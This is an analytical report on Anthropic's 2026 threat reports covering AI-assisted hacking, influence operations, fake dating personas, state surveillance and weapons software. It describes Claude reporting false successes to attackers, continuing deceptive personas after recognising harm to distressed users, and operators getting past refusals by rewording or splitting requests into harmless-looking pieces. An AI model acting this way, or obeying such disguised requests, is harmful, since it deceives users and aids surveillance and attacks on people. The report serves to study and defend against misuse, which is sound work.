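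Two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic says the two were among several operators, though CyberScoop describes the operation as the work of two undergraduates.

The group built automated workflows that ran day and night. Agents examined the software inside network equipment and security products, suggested where flaws might be, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the products in the group's own laboratory. If the code failed, the agents changed it and tried again. The operators refined the workflows and used the results.

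One workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. They may not all be real, because Claude had reported false successes to the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 the previous autumn. Laboratory tests can catch such errors by showing whether an exploit works on a copy of the target. The group behind the workflow did confirm several unknown flaws in a major security product of the kind organisations use to detect intruders, and it had working exploits for several families of network equipment. Anthropic does not say whether it told the makers about the flaws, which stay dangerous after a ban until someone fixes them.

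The group targeted about 50 organisations, including shops, schools and government agencies. It took student data from an education technology company, gained the ability to alter a retailer's live systems, and obtained names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also writes that the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China. That is consistent with the Southeast Asian theft if the automated workflows took those records, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

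It is also unclear whom the group was working for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and notes that 13 agents collected foreign military and government documents, all of them public, on subjects that interest Chinese state intelligence, but it does not say that the state ordered the operation. Break-ins at Chinese companies would be unusual for foreign espionage, and students who want jobs in offensive security have their own reasons to collect exploits.

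Anthropic banned the accounts associated with the group and added monitoring for related activity. The group had saved its instructions, target lists and stolen passwords between sessions. If it also kept copies outside Claude, it could have moved much of the operation to another model.

### A hacktivist's list of names

GTG-50029 was politically motivated. In the spring of 2026, a French speaker used Claude through stolen API keys for a month to attack political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic describes the targets only as European and affiliated with one political movement. Loupia (2026), in *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations*, identified the movement as the French far right and reported that the victims included a political party.

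Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14 of them. The espionage group GTG-1002 broke into only a handful of about 30 targets. The two rates are hard to compare, though, because small political organisations are likely to have weaker defences than technology companies and government agencies.

The hacktivist chose the targets and used a framework of agents to examine websites, review code and check one another's findings. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software. The attack worked on at least four sites. Agents extracted about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacktivist also took lists of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications,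 some from children.

The hacktivist then had Claude help build a search engine for the stolen data. It combined the new material with tens of millions of records from older breaches, including national health identifiers, and let visitors to a hidden website search by name for people connected with the movement. This may do more lasting harm than the break-ins, because the people in the index can't make their political views private again. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaign, but doesn't say whether the search engine went offline.

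French reporting has both supported and complicated the case. *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d'extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026), an investigation for the news site L'Informé, covers what appears to be the same campaign. The hacker sought data on people including members of a far-right party, users of a discussion forum and subscribers to the magazine *Frontières*. *Fuites chez Frontières* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported the same day that security flaws at the magazine had put the data of tens of thousands of subscribers at risk.

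Paquette found that the hacker had used at least one Chinese AI model as well as Claude, and left open whether one person or a team was responsible. But Anthropic treats the search engine as remarkable because one person made it. If a team was responsible, the case is weaker evidence of what Claude can do for an individual. If a Chinese model did a large part of the work, blocking Claude would have hindered the campaign less than Anthropic's account suggests.

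### Whether sophistication identifies an attacker

Anthropic argues that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication, because a hacktivist, scattered criminals and a state espionage group all ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Investigators have long taken sophisticated attacks as a sign of a state and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop.

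An invented example shows how sophistication could become a weaker sign of a state attacker. Suppose states carry out 10% of attacks, and 60% of state attacks look sophisticated, compared with 5% of all others. An attack that looks sophisticated then has a 57% chance of coming from a state. If AI raises the figure for other attackers from 5% to 30%, the chance drops to 18%. Sophistication would still be slight evidence of a state attacker, since 18% is more than 10%, but an investigator who attributed every sophisticated attack to a state would usually be wrong.

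The real percentages are unknown, and they can't be estimated from a few cases that Anthropic selected for being notable. The cases show that a small group can now run an operation that looks well staffed. They give weaker support to a stronger claim in one of Anthropic's headings, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One of the students in Changsha was qualified enough to interview for a professional hacking job, ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts, and Anthropic does not establish how skilled the French hacktivist was without AI.

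The French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR (2026), describes a counterexample from outside Anthropic, malware that uses Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code every hour. CERT-FR considers that building such a program suggests fairly sophisticated developers, and the same may be true of GTG-20006's repair system. The struggling newcomers that Hughes and colleagues found on underground forums also suggest that skill still matters.

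"Sophisticated" can also describe either the originality of an operation or the amount of work behind it. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and lists stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment as the usual ways in. It also reports zero-days and an undocumented WordPress flaw, which is consistent if the flaws were new but the types of attack were familiar. The operations most resembled state operations in the amount of work involved, with custom tools, many victims at once and large volumes of sorted data. Investigators who judge attackers by the amount of work have more reason to change their habits than those who judge them by originality.

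Investigators can still use other evidence to tell attackers apart, including their goals. GTG-20006 sought access to Ukrainian ministries and drone designs, the ShinyHunters suspects wanted data they could sell, and the hacktivist wanted the names of political opponents. Anthropic says that intent is now the main difference between such actors. Microsoft attributed the hotel attacks by comparing their techniques, tools and victims with those of earlier campaigns. It found similarities with Forest Blizzard, another Russian group, but judged the overlap with Midnight Blizzard to be stronger. Such comparisons could become harder if attackers continually rewrite their tools or all use the same public frameworks.

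Even a detailed record of an attack may not identify the attacker. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security's researchers knew how someone had used Claude to steal tax and voter information in the Mexican government break-ins, but not who it was. Investigators often failed to identify hackers before AI too, so the case offers only modest support for Anthropic's claim.

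### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes". It argues that autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, while severity depends on many other things. It adds that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises.

GTG-10007 provides the clearest support, because the same people ran both kinds of work and the most autonomous part of the operation was probably the least harmful. Their 13 collection agents ran unsupervised on a schedule and gathered public documents. The operators took a direct part in break-ins at Chinese organisations, where they could harvest passwords and private data.

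GTG-20006 is harder to classify. Anthropic first presents it as an example of growing autonomy, and later as a case in which a human made each targeting decision. Anthropic also mentions scheduled jobs that took data from victims' cloud storage with no human involved. Readers can't check Anthropic's strongest evidence, the serious operations that humans directed at every step, because Anthropic doesn't name them and none of these four operations fits that description.

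Autonomy and severity can rise together even if they are separate. A theft from 200 organisations is usually worse than the same theft from one, so anything that lets a criminal handle more victims tends to increase the total harm. Guru and colleagues also attribute GTG-1002's maximum risk score to its scaffolding, which is hard to reconcile with the view that autonomy and severity are completely separate. Anthropic's evidence fits the more modest claim that autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for serious harm, but can multiply harm that an attacker already intends.

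An alert triggered by long stretches of unsupervised work might catch GTG-10007's document collectors but miss a spy who directs Claude one command at a time inside a ministry's network. To find the spy, Anthropic would have to recognise what the commands do and whose network they run on.

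## Fake news sites, fake accounts and fake dating profiles, 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, which are attempts to manipulate public debate by deception, usually with the organiser hidden. Unlike hacking, which leaves traces in victims' networks, propaganda is meant to pass for ordinary opinion. Those responsible included government officials, state media staff, private firms and an opposition movement in exile.

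A social media company usually notices such a campaign once its posts are circulating. Anthropic can notice it sooner, because its organizers ask Claude to plan the campaign, choose targets, write the posts and build the software to publish them. Anthropic can no longer see the operation once someone copies the finished text to a website or reads it out on the radio. It then depends on outside sources and may never find text that an editor has reworded. This problem is common among AI companies because threat actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts and rarely keep to one platform, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) points out.

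### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic rates each operation's reach on a scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It has six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It stays in one community but appears on several platforms, or it reaches several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
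4. It leaves social media and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

A rumour that circulates only among one party's supporters on X is in Category One of the Breakout Scale. If a national newspaper repeats it, it moves to Category Four, however few people read the article. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale relies on things researchers can observe as soon as a post appears, so they can use it without measuring whether anyone's behaviour changed. The scale therefore can't show whether the content convinced anyone, only where it travelled.

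### A radio station in Bangui

Anthropic placed one operation in Category Four. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. The operator supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and graphics that praised Russia and the government and attacked France and the opposition. Most of the material looked like the work of a local journalist.

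The operator also used Claude to manage the station's staff. Claude drafted employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and wrote the criteria for judging employees' articles. The operator scored the articles against these criteria and asked Claude which employees to keep or dismiss. The operator also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and kept files on opposition politicians.

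Outside sources provide good evidence about the organisation behind the station. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) draws on 1,400 leaked pages from Politology, once the influence branch of the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Wagner created the station in 2017, and Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in December 2023. A former insider had already described disinformation campaigns, cash payments and intimidation in Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*. These sources confirm that the propaganda system exists, but the evidence of Claude's part in it comes from Anthropic, which judged that its user was Politology's local media coordinator.

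In May 2024 the station also published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a consultant for an American aid organisation, and called him an American spy. Armed Wagner men had seized him a few days earlier, and he remained in detention until April 2026. The leaked documents list 39 articles about him in African media, for which Politology budgeted $22,750, or about $580 each. Claude has no known connection with that campaign, but the price suggests that even when writing is cheap, propagandists still have to pay to get it published.

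The Category Four rating is weaker evidence of the operation's reach than it seems. Nimmo reserved the category for content that mainstream media pick up, but Radio Lengo Songo was part of the operation. Anthropic also found that local news outlets carried the material, which better supports the rating, but it gives no audience figures. Politology's documents claimed that one campaign of 20 publications had reached as many as 2.7 million people, though propagandists have an obvious reason to exaggerate when they report to whoever pays them.

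### Seventy news sites and one advertising agency

Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles.

Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. It sometimes turned one story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences, and it added politics to stories that had none. Because the articles had no consistent ideology, Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence to clients, like the commercial service Anthropic had exposed in spring 2025.

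The first sign of the network came on 11 September 2025, when its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, but its report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban apparently came at least 11 weeks after those articles appeared.

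Anthropic suspects that at least one client had a stake in that conflict. The network's Congo page was its most shared at first, and most of the fake personas that followed its X accounts in the early weeks had ties to the country. The article count is weaker evidence, because only 318 of the 8,913 articles (3.6%) were about Congo. Anthropic found no sign that a government had directed the work.

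Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because few real people seemed to engage with the articles. However, the operator had also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, with several links in each to other pages on the same site. If the agency mainly wanted search traffic, likes and shares on X would be a poor measure of its success. Anthropic gives no figures for search traffic.

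### An election platform for Malaysia

In the Malaysian case, an actor used Claude Code to build a platform for running a whole campaign. The platform combined census data, past election results and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it looked for divisions over race, religion and royalty. It also controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, *Malaysia Pulse*, which rewrote real Malaysian reporting and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media with the original source removed.

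The actor sold access to the platform as a service and used Claude to help prepare dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Anthropic also saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account. The request does not show that the prime minister knew about it, and Anthropic does not say who the client was.

The dashboards showed engagement in the millions for one official's account, but they may largely have counted the platform's own activity, because users could set how many fake views each target received. Anthropic found no sign that the operation had spread into real communities, so it rated the operation Category Two.

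Anthropic reported "clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, but did not explain what they were. According to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*, the company named in the case denied the accusation and blamed a similarity of names. Readers cannot tell from Anthropic's account who is right.

The report caused more public reaction in Malaysia than the operation seems to have. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) described politicians' calls for a joint investigation and stronger laws. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) reported that the communications ministry told parliament in November that the communications regulator was seeking more information from Anthropic. Anthropic said the actor had tried to win a contract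 with the same regulator, apparently without success.

### An activist's double

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, is an exiled group that opposes both the Iranian government and the monarchists who want to replace it. Anthropic linked a network of Claude users to the MEK and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the users worked for the council's official media.

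They shared an AI agent called Viktor, whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and MEK doctrine. The files let Viktor keep producing material in the same style without a person directing every session. References to managers, contracts and an approval committee suggest someone coordinated the work, though Anthropic could not verify how much central control there was.

One user had the agent copy a real activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The network analysed almost 52,000 archived messages and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people in Iran by city, age, occupation, politics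 and arrest history.

Anthropic put this operation in Category Two as well, since its material appeared mainly in the council's own media and on accounts that amplified them. The rating is a poor guide to how much danger the activist's contacts face. A list of government opponents with their arrest records could seriously harm the people on it if the Iranian authorities obtained it, even if nobody saw the network's public posts.

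### The other five

The remaining operations ranged from one person with a script to three Iranian institutions. The table gives Anthropic's account of each.

| Actor | Main audience | Reach | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people producing material for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's English-language viewers | No category given; from about 2,000 views on Telegram to live broadcast | Internal detection |
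| Users tied to three Iranian propaganda institutions | Iranians and foreign audiences in several languages | Category Three | Internal investigation |
| One supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League party | Rural supporters with limited literacy | Category Three | Internal investigation |
| One political and retail marketer in Kenya | Kenyans on social media | Category One | Tip from OpenAI |
| One user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Social media users, UN bodies and European politicians | Category Three | Internal investigation |

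The distinction between Categories Two and Three is weak. Nimmo's third category requires content to reach several communities, but Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos had spread beyond the channels and accounts that posted them. By his definition, the videos could belong in Category Two.

Anthropic's account of the Emirati operation is also inconsistent. The user ran about 300 fake accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and wrote testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Anthropic refers in its overview of trends to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but says in the case study that it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. Whether the testimony was delivered matters because a speech to the council could affect policy without attracting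 much attention on social media.

### Refusals and second attempts

Claude refused some of this work. In the Bangui case, it would not name real people as militants when the operator wanted to provoke the security forces into acting against them. In the Malaysian case, it identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly described a psychological operation.

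The operators then usually asked for something milder that served the same purpose. The operator in Bangui attributed accusations to anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out the political bias in the staff scores, the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept using them. The Malaysian actor negotiated more innocuous wording. In one of the Russian state media cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

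These refusals did some good, because an accusation that names no one is less dangerous to its intended target. But Claude judged each request mostly on its wording, and the operators could change the wording without changing their plans. A rejected request can help an investigator because it shows what the user wanted before rewording it. Anthropic does not say whether its detection systems look for pairs of rejected and reworded requests.

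### Reach and influence

Anthropic concludes that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that it spread furthest where state media carried it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) similarly reports no evidence that a foreign operation that tried to exploit American worries about data centres spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

The finding of low reach is plausible, since operators can post as much as they like through fake accounts but can't make real people follow them. It also partly reflects when Anthropic intervened, because it banned some operators before they had time to build an audience. Their low reach therefore doesn't show how many people they would have reached without the bans.

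Claude's contribution to state media is hard to judge because these outlets already had an audience. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles that appeared on Russian outlets, and spread false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Several outlets repeated the same story so that it looked independently confirmed. Claude let one employee produce much more, but Russian outlets would presumably have published attacks on Sandu without it. Anthropic cannot say what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude. Anthropic's ban probably came after the vote, given the period its report covers.

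Reach is a poor measure of influence. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that influence should be measured by how people's behaviour changed compared with what they would probably have done otherwise. A false story about France that reaches a million listeners has no effect if everyone who distrusts France afterwards would have distrusted it anyway. If three of a copied Telegram account's 30 contacts join a protest because of its messages, the account has influenced people despite its small reach. Anthropic does not make this comparison for any of the nine operations.

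The Breakout Scale suits campaigns meant to go viral, and several of these were not. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also considers people's individual conversations with AI and how well fake personas fit into a community. Anthropic called for new measures of relationship-building in April 2025 but still relied on the Breakout Scale 17 months later. The low ratings are therefore reasonable evidence that these campaigns did not spread widely, but weak evidence that the MEK's private conversations or the Emirati lobbying had no effect.

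### The dating apps

The operation with the largest audience that Anthropic could count was commercial. GTG-15001, an app studio in China, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 users. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per user.

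The apps targeted Americans and promised that everyone on them was human. About three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were Claude personas, and the rest belonged to real people the studio paid. These workers made the whole app seem genuine by making video calls and following users back on social media, which Claude could not do. When a worker had to write a message, another company's model suggested three replies. Users got a limited number of matches and messages, and paid for more.

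In summer 2025, Anthropic found a Telegram bot that helped romance scammers write to their targets. GTG-15001 largely replaced the human scammer with Claude, which held the conversations. The operation made money from the conversations themselves, whereas the network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* used dating personas to win people's trust and then offered them fraudulent cryptocurrency investments.

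No single exchange revealed the fraud, because the standing instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, where users may have the same conversations knowing that they are talking to software. The deception depended on what the studio had told its users and how it charged them, and Claude could see neither. The instructions did forbid the personas to admit that they were automated, but developers of role-play apps also commonly instruct a model to stay in character.

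In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character. In some of these, users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude may not have had enough information to recognise the whole scheme, but it had enough to respond differently to a person in distress.

The evidence outside the conversations was much clearer. The studio's documentation described features that stayed hidden while Apple and Google reviewed the apps, and its software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The maker of an honest companion app would have no reason to do either. The accounts were also linked to the studio. Most came through Chinese proxy networks that resell access to Claude, many belonged to throwaway organisations, and some belonged to the studio's own employees.

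Anthropic does not say which of these signals came first. It says its general systems for detecting account abuse often catch accounts from such proxy networks, so it could have banned many of these without understanding the dating business. After the investigation, it banned the accounts it attributed to the studio and gave details to Apple, Google and the other AI companies involved. It does not say how much money users spent, or whether anyone told them that most of their matches were software.

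## State surveillance and weapons software, 2026

The dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an honest role-play app. Work on a surveillance system or a guided rocket can be similarly hard to recognize, because much of it is ordinary programming, translation and report writing. Anthropic's September 2026 report contains ten surveillance cases and six weapons cases, all involving Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Several users hid the purpose of their work by splitting it into requests that each looked harmless.

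### A phone-surveillance platform for Mali

A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a national surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile operators. It can recognise someone's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or a VPN, infer secret meetings, and match people against the national biometric register.

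Anthropic writes in one place that the platform monitors all these SIM cards, but in another only that it can surveil all three networks. AfriqueITNews' *Le Mali a utilisé l'IA Claude pour espionner ses citoyens* (2026) reports the stronger claim, that the system constantly scans the 25 million cards. It is unclear how much the platform collects.

Malian law forbids the disclosure of certain surveillance records without a court order. One part of the platform writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters, and the consultant had its warrant requirement removed. The control is now off by default, and the agency can keep the data indefinitely. This can be a very small edit in code, so an automatic filter has little to detect. The effect on Malians could be very serious, since Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented the security services detaining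 and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether Claude wrote the dossiers. Its overview says Claude designed the software but did not analyse the dossiers, while the case study says the consultant directed Claude to generate them. Both accounts could be roughly right if Claude wrote the dossier component and a model on the agency's own machines now runs it. But if Claude wrote dossiers on real people, their phone records passed through Anthropic's systems, and the safeguards had much more than code to examine.

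The client was a government, so Anthropic was judging a state's security policy as well as a customer's conduct. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers this an uncomfortable position for AI companies in general, because they make value judgements for whole societies without democratic oversight (WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The Mali case is one of the easier ones to judge, because the consultant designed the platform to get round the country's own law.

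### Recruiting informants in Syria

The person or group behind GTG-14010 worked in Chinese, knew no Arabic, and wanted informants in Syria. The main targets were Uyghur fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army, in units that China classifies as terrorist.

The actor used its own tools to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into Chinese-language profiles of people who might respond to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The actor also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

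Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and acted as an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the deception was convincing. The actor offered to pay for reports on the Uyghur units. Anthropic calls this attempted recruitment and does not report that anyone agreed.

The actor also had Claude locate Uyghur businesses in Syria and plan a campaign against journalists at the *Uyghur Post*, using mass complaints and automated accounts. These targets are hard to explain as counter-terrorism, although any government might want information about armed groups it considers terrorists.

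Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale, but it still helped at every stage from choosing targets to coaching the actor during live conversations. Although a task like translating a greeting shows very little about its purpose, the purpose of much of this work was clear because Claude had also scored people for how approachable they were.

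### Chinese police and state security

"Stability maintenance" is the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic banned accounts behind three such operations. It tracks the operations together as GTG-14021 and links them to city-level police and state security bodies.

A police internet unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The unit also monitored "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", an account that publishes protest footage from inside China.

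In another case, a state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and human rights organisations abroad. It asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. The bureau also wrote a manual of its method for colleagues, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the Chinese state. That prompt should have removed most of the doubt about why the bureau wanted the march's route, which someone hoping to join the march might also ask for.

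The third involved a user at a police academy. Claude refused to process and write a weekly stability maintenance report, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The control measures included stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning, and closely watching their movements and communications.

Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had performed unevenly. Besides the refusal that a user overcame, it reported that Claude had complied across many sessions in another operation without any intervention. It is using these failures to develop new safeguards and train its models. It did not publish the wording that overcame the refusal, which would help outsiders tell whether the user disguised the request and Claude needed more context, or the user simply insisted and Claude gave in despite having the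 context.

### Two Iranian units and 16 accounts

The two Iranian units of GTG-34007 had 16 Claude accounts between them. Anthropic found no shared code or staff, but both units supplied a central case-management system called Arman. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the units were associated with Iran's paramilitary domestic security forces.

One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. The organisation claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, a figure it may have had reason to inflate. Its staff used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, which led to a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

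The other unit, in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering work. It built tools for identifying the people behind phone numbers and messaging accounts, a fake page for collecting national identity numbers, and a bot for mass-reporting Telegram accounts. It also finished a Firefox extension that appeared to show prayer times but collected people's identities from social networks. A member of the unit used the extension on a large scale.

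Claude refused requests that were openly about profiling or propaganda, but the safeguards let through many of the requests for surveillance software. The refusals gave Iranians only limited protection, because the unit in Qom could do the profiling itself once it had the tools. The other unit got its list of 39 accounts by asking for social-network analysis, which companies and academics also use.

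Arman should have been easier to recognise. A person's file had fields for their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labelled "action". Claude built the interface from the system's source code, so it probably had access to at least some of these labels.

### Cheaper surveillance

The remaining surveillance cases range from religious dossiers to naval reconnaissance:

- A commercial platform sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and politics. Anthropic linked it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, and banned the account during the pilot stage.
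- A Chinese intelligence desk compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Presbyterians.
- A probable Chinese government contractor turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings on threats to political stability.
- One Iranian actor profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and another tracked American warships from public data.
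- A third Iranian actor built malware and fake login pages to spy on people inside Iran.

Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target (Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026)). The cases support his point about targets, since most of them belong to groups that these governments have watched for years.

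The evidence on labor savings is thinner. In its most striking example, Anthropic says the religious affairs desk shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. The detailed case study describes one operator doing a team's work, but it doesn't give earlier staff numbers or a count of finished investigations.

Cheaper surveillance can still put more people at risk. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, argues that people have often had privacy because analysts' time was expensive, not because their information was secret. Governments could keep watching the same communities, as Klein says, but open files on far more people in them.

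The team tested this with invented social media posts from protest movements. Models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people were of interest. A typical set of posts contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

In another test, six models read a week of real tweets from each of 1,697 anonymised users and guessed where the users lived. For 135 users (8%), at least one model guessed within a kilometre of home, although the team thought 23 of those were mostly lucky guesses. Most of the remaining 112 users had mentioned a street, a student residence or a named venue.

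### A rocket test in Yemen

Anthropic describes conventional weapons as a category of misuse that is new since its November 2025 report. GTG-87001, a cell in northern Yemen, seems to have had the most advanced weapons project that Anthropic found. The cell was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a target range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle.

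The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a weapon in flight. They ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They also hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. The safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members returned to ask Claude for help finding out why it had failed. Their request is good evidence that the test failed, since they had little reason to invent a failure. It does not show whether Claude's code was at fault, because rockets can also fail for mechanical reasons. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service, but it would have been less likely to learn of a success, because the cell would not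 have needed help troubleshooting it.

Anthropic did not name the group. *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story published by Naharnet, identified the Houthis as the likely group because they control much of northern Yemen. That is a reasonable inference from the location, but the story contains no other evidence for it.

### A drone swarm and 12 targets in Taiwan

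GTG-27005 was a small team of freelancers in Russia who began building a swarm of explosive drones in mid-May 2026. They designed the software so that a drone could choose a target, including a person, and detonate without a human decision. They trained its target recognition on footage of fighting in Ukraine and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region for demonstration strikes.

The team tested the system in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that it flew. The freelancers claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and two state technology programmes, which Anthropic could not verify. They used eight of their nine Claude accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer could have read most of the accounts without finding any weapons work.

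In the Chinese air-defence case, GTG-17002, a user whom Anthropic judged to be a defence researcher linked to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences had Claude build about 16 software modules for planning how to jam and suppress an opponent's air defences. The program ranked radars, missile sites and command posts in order of priority for suppression. The clearest warning came partway through the project, when the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and major air bases.

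The change gave the program new targets, but its code could have stayed almost the same, so a filter that examined only the code might not have flagged it. The scenario is strong evidence of what the researcher had in mind but weaker evidence of a planned attack, since Taiwan is an obvious example for anyone who studies air defence for the Chinese military. Anthropic does not say how accurate the program's results were.

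The other three weapons cases involved mostly paperwork and research. One user, probably connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer, had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods despite trade controls. The editor of an internal Chinese defence publication had Claude gather public information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers.

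### The problem of divided requests

The Iranian malware developer, GTG-30006, provides the best comparison between open and disguised requests. This actor used free accounts in 16 organisations with one user each, and has no reported connection with the two units that had 16 accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, though that rate matters more because a careful actor has little reason to ask openly.

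Even a high refusal rate may not stop a project. Suppose a surveillance program needs 30 pieces of code and Claude refuses to write three of them, or 10%. The actor still has 27 pieces, and the refusals stop the project only if the actor can't write the other three by hand or get them from another model.

Refusing the harmless-looking pieces too would affect a lot of honest work. Farmers and film crews use drones that need steering software, marketing companies sort social media posts by opinion, and almost every business has a database with a web interface. In the Moscow case, Anthropic found that the requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane. But Claude also wrote briefings to the manager's director that explicitly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls.

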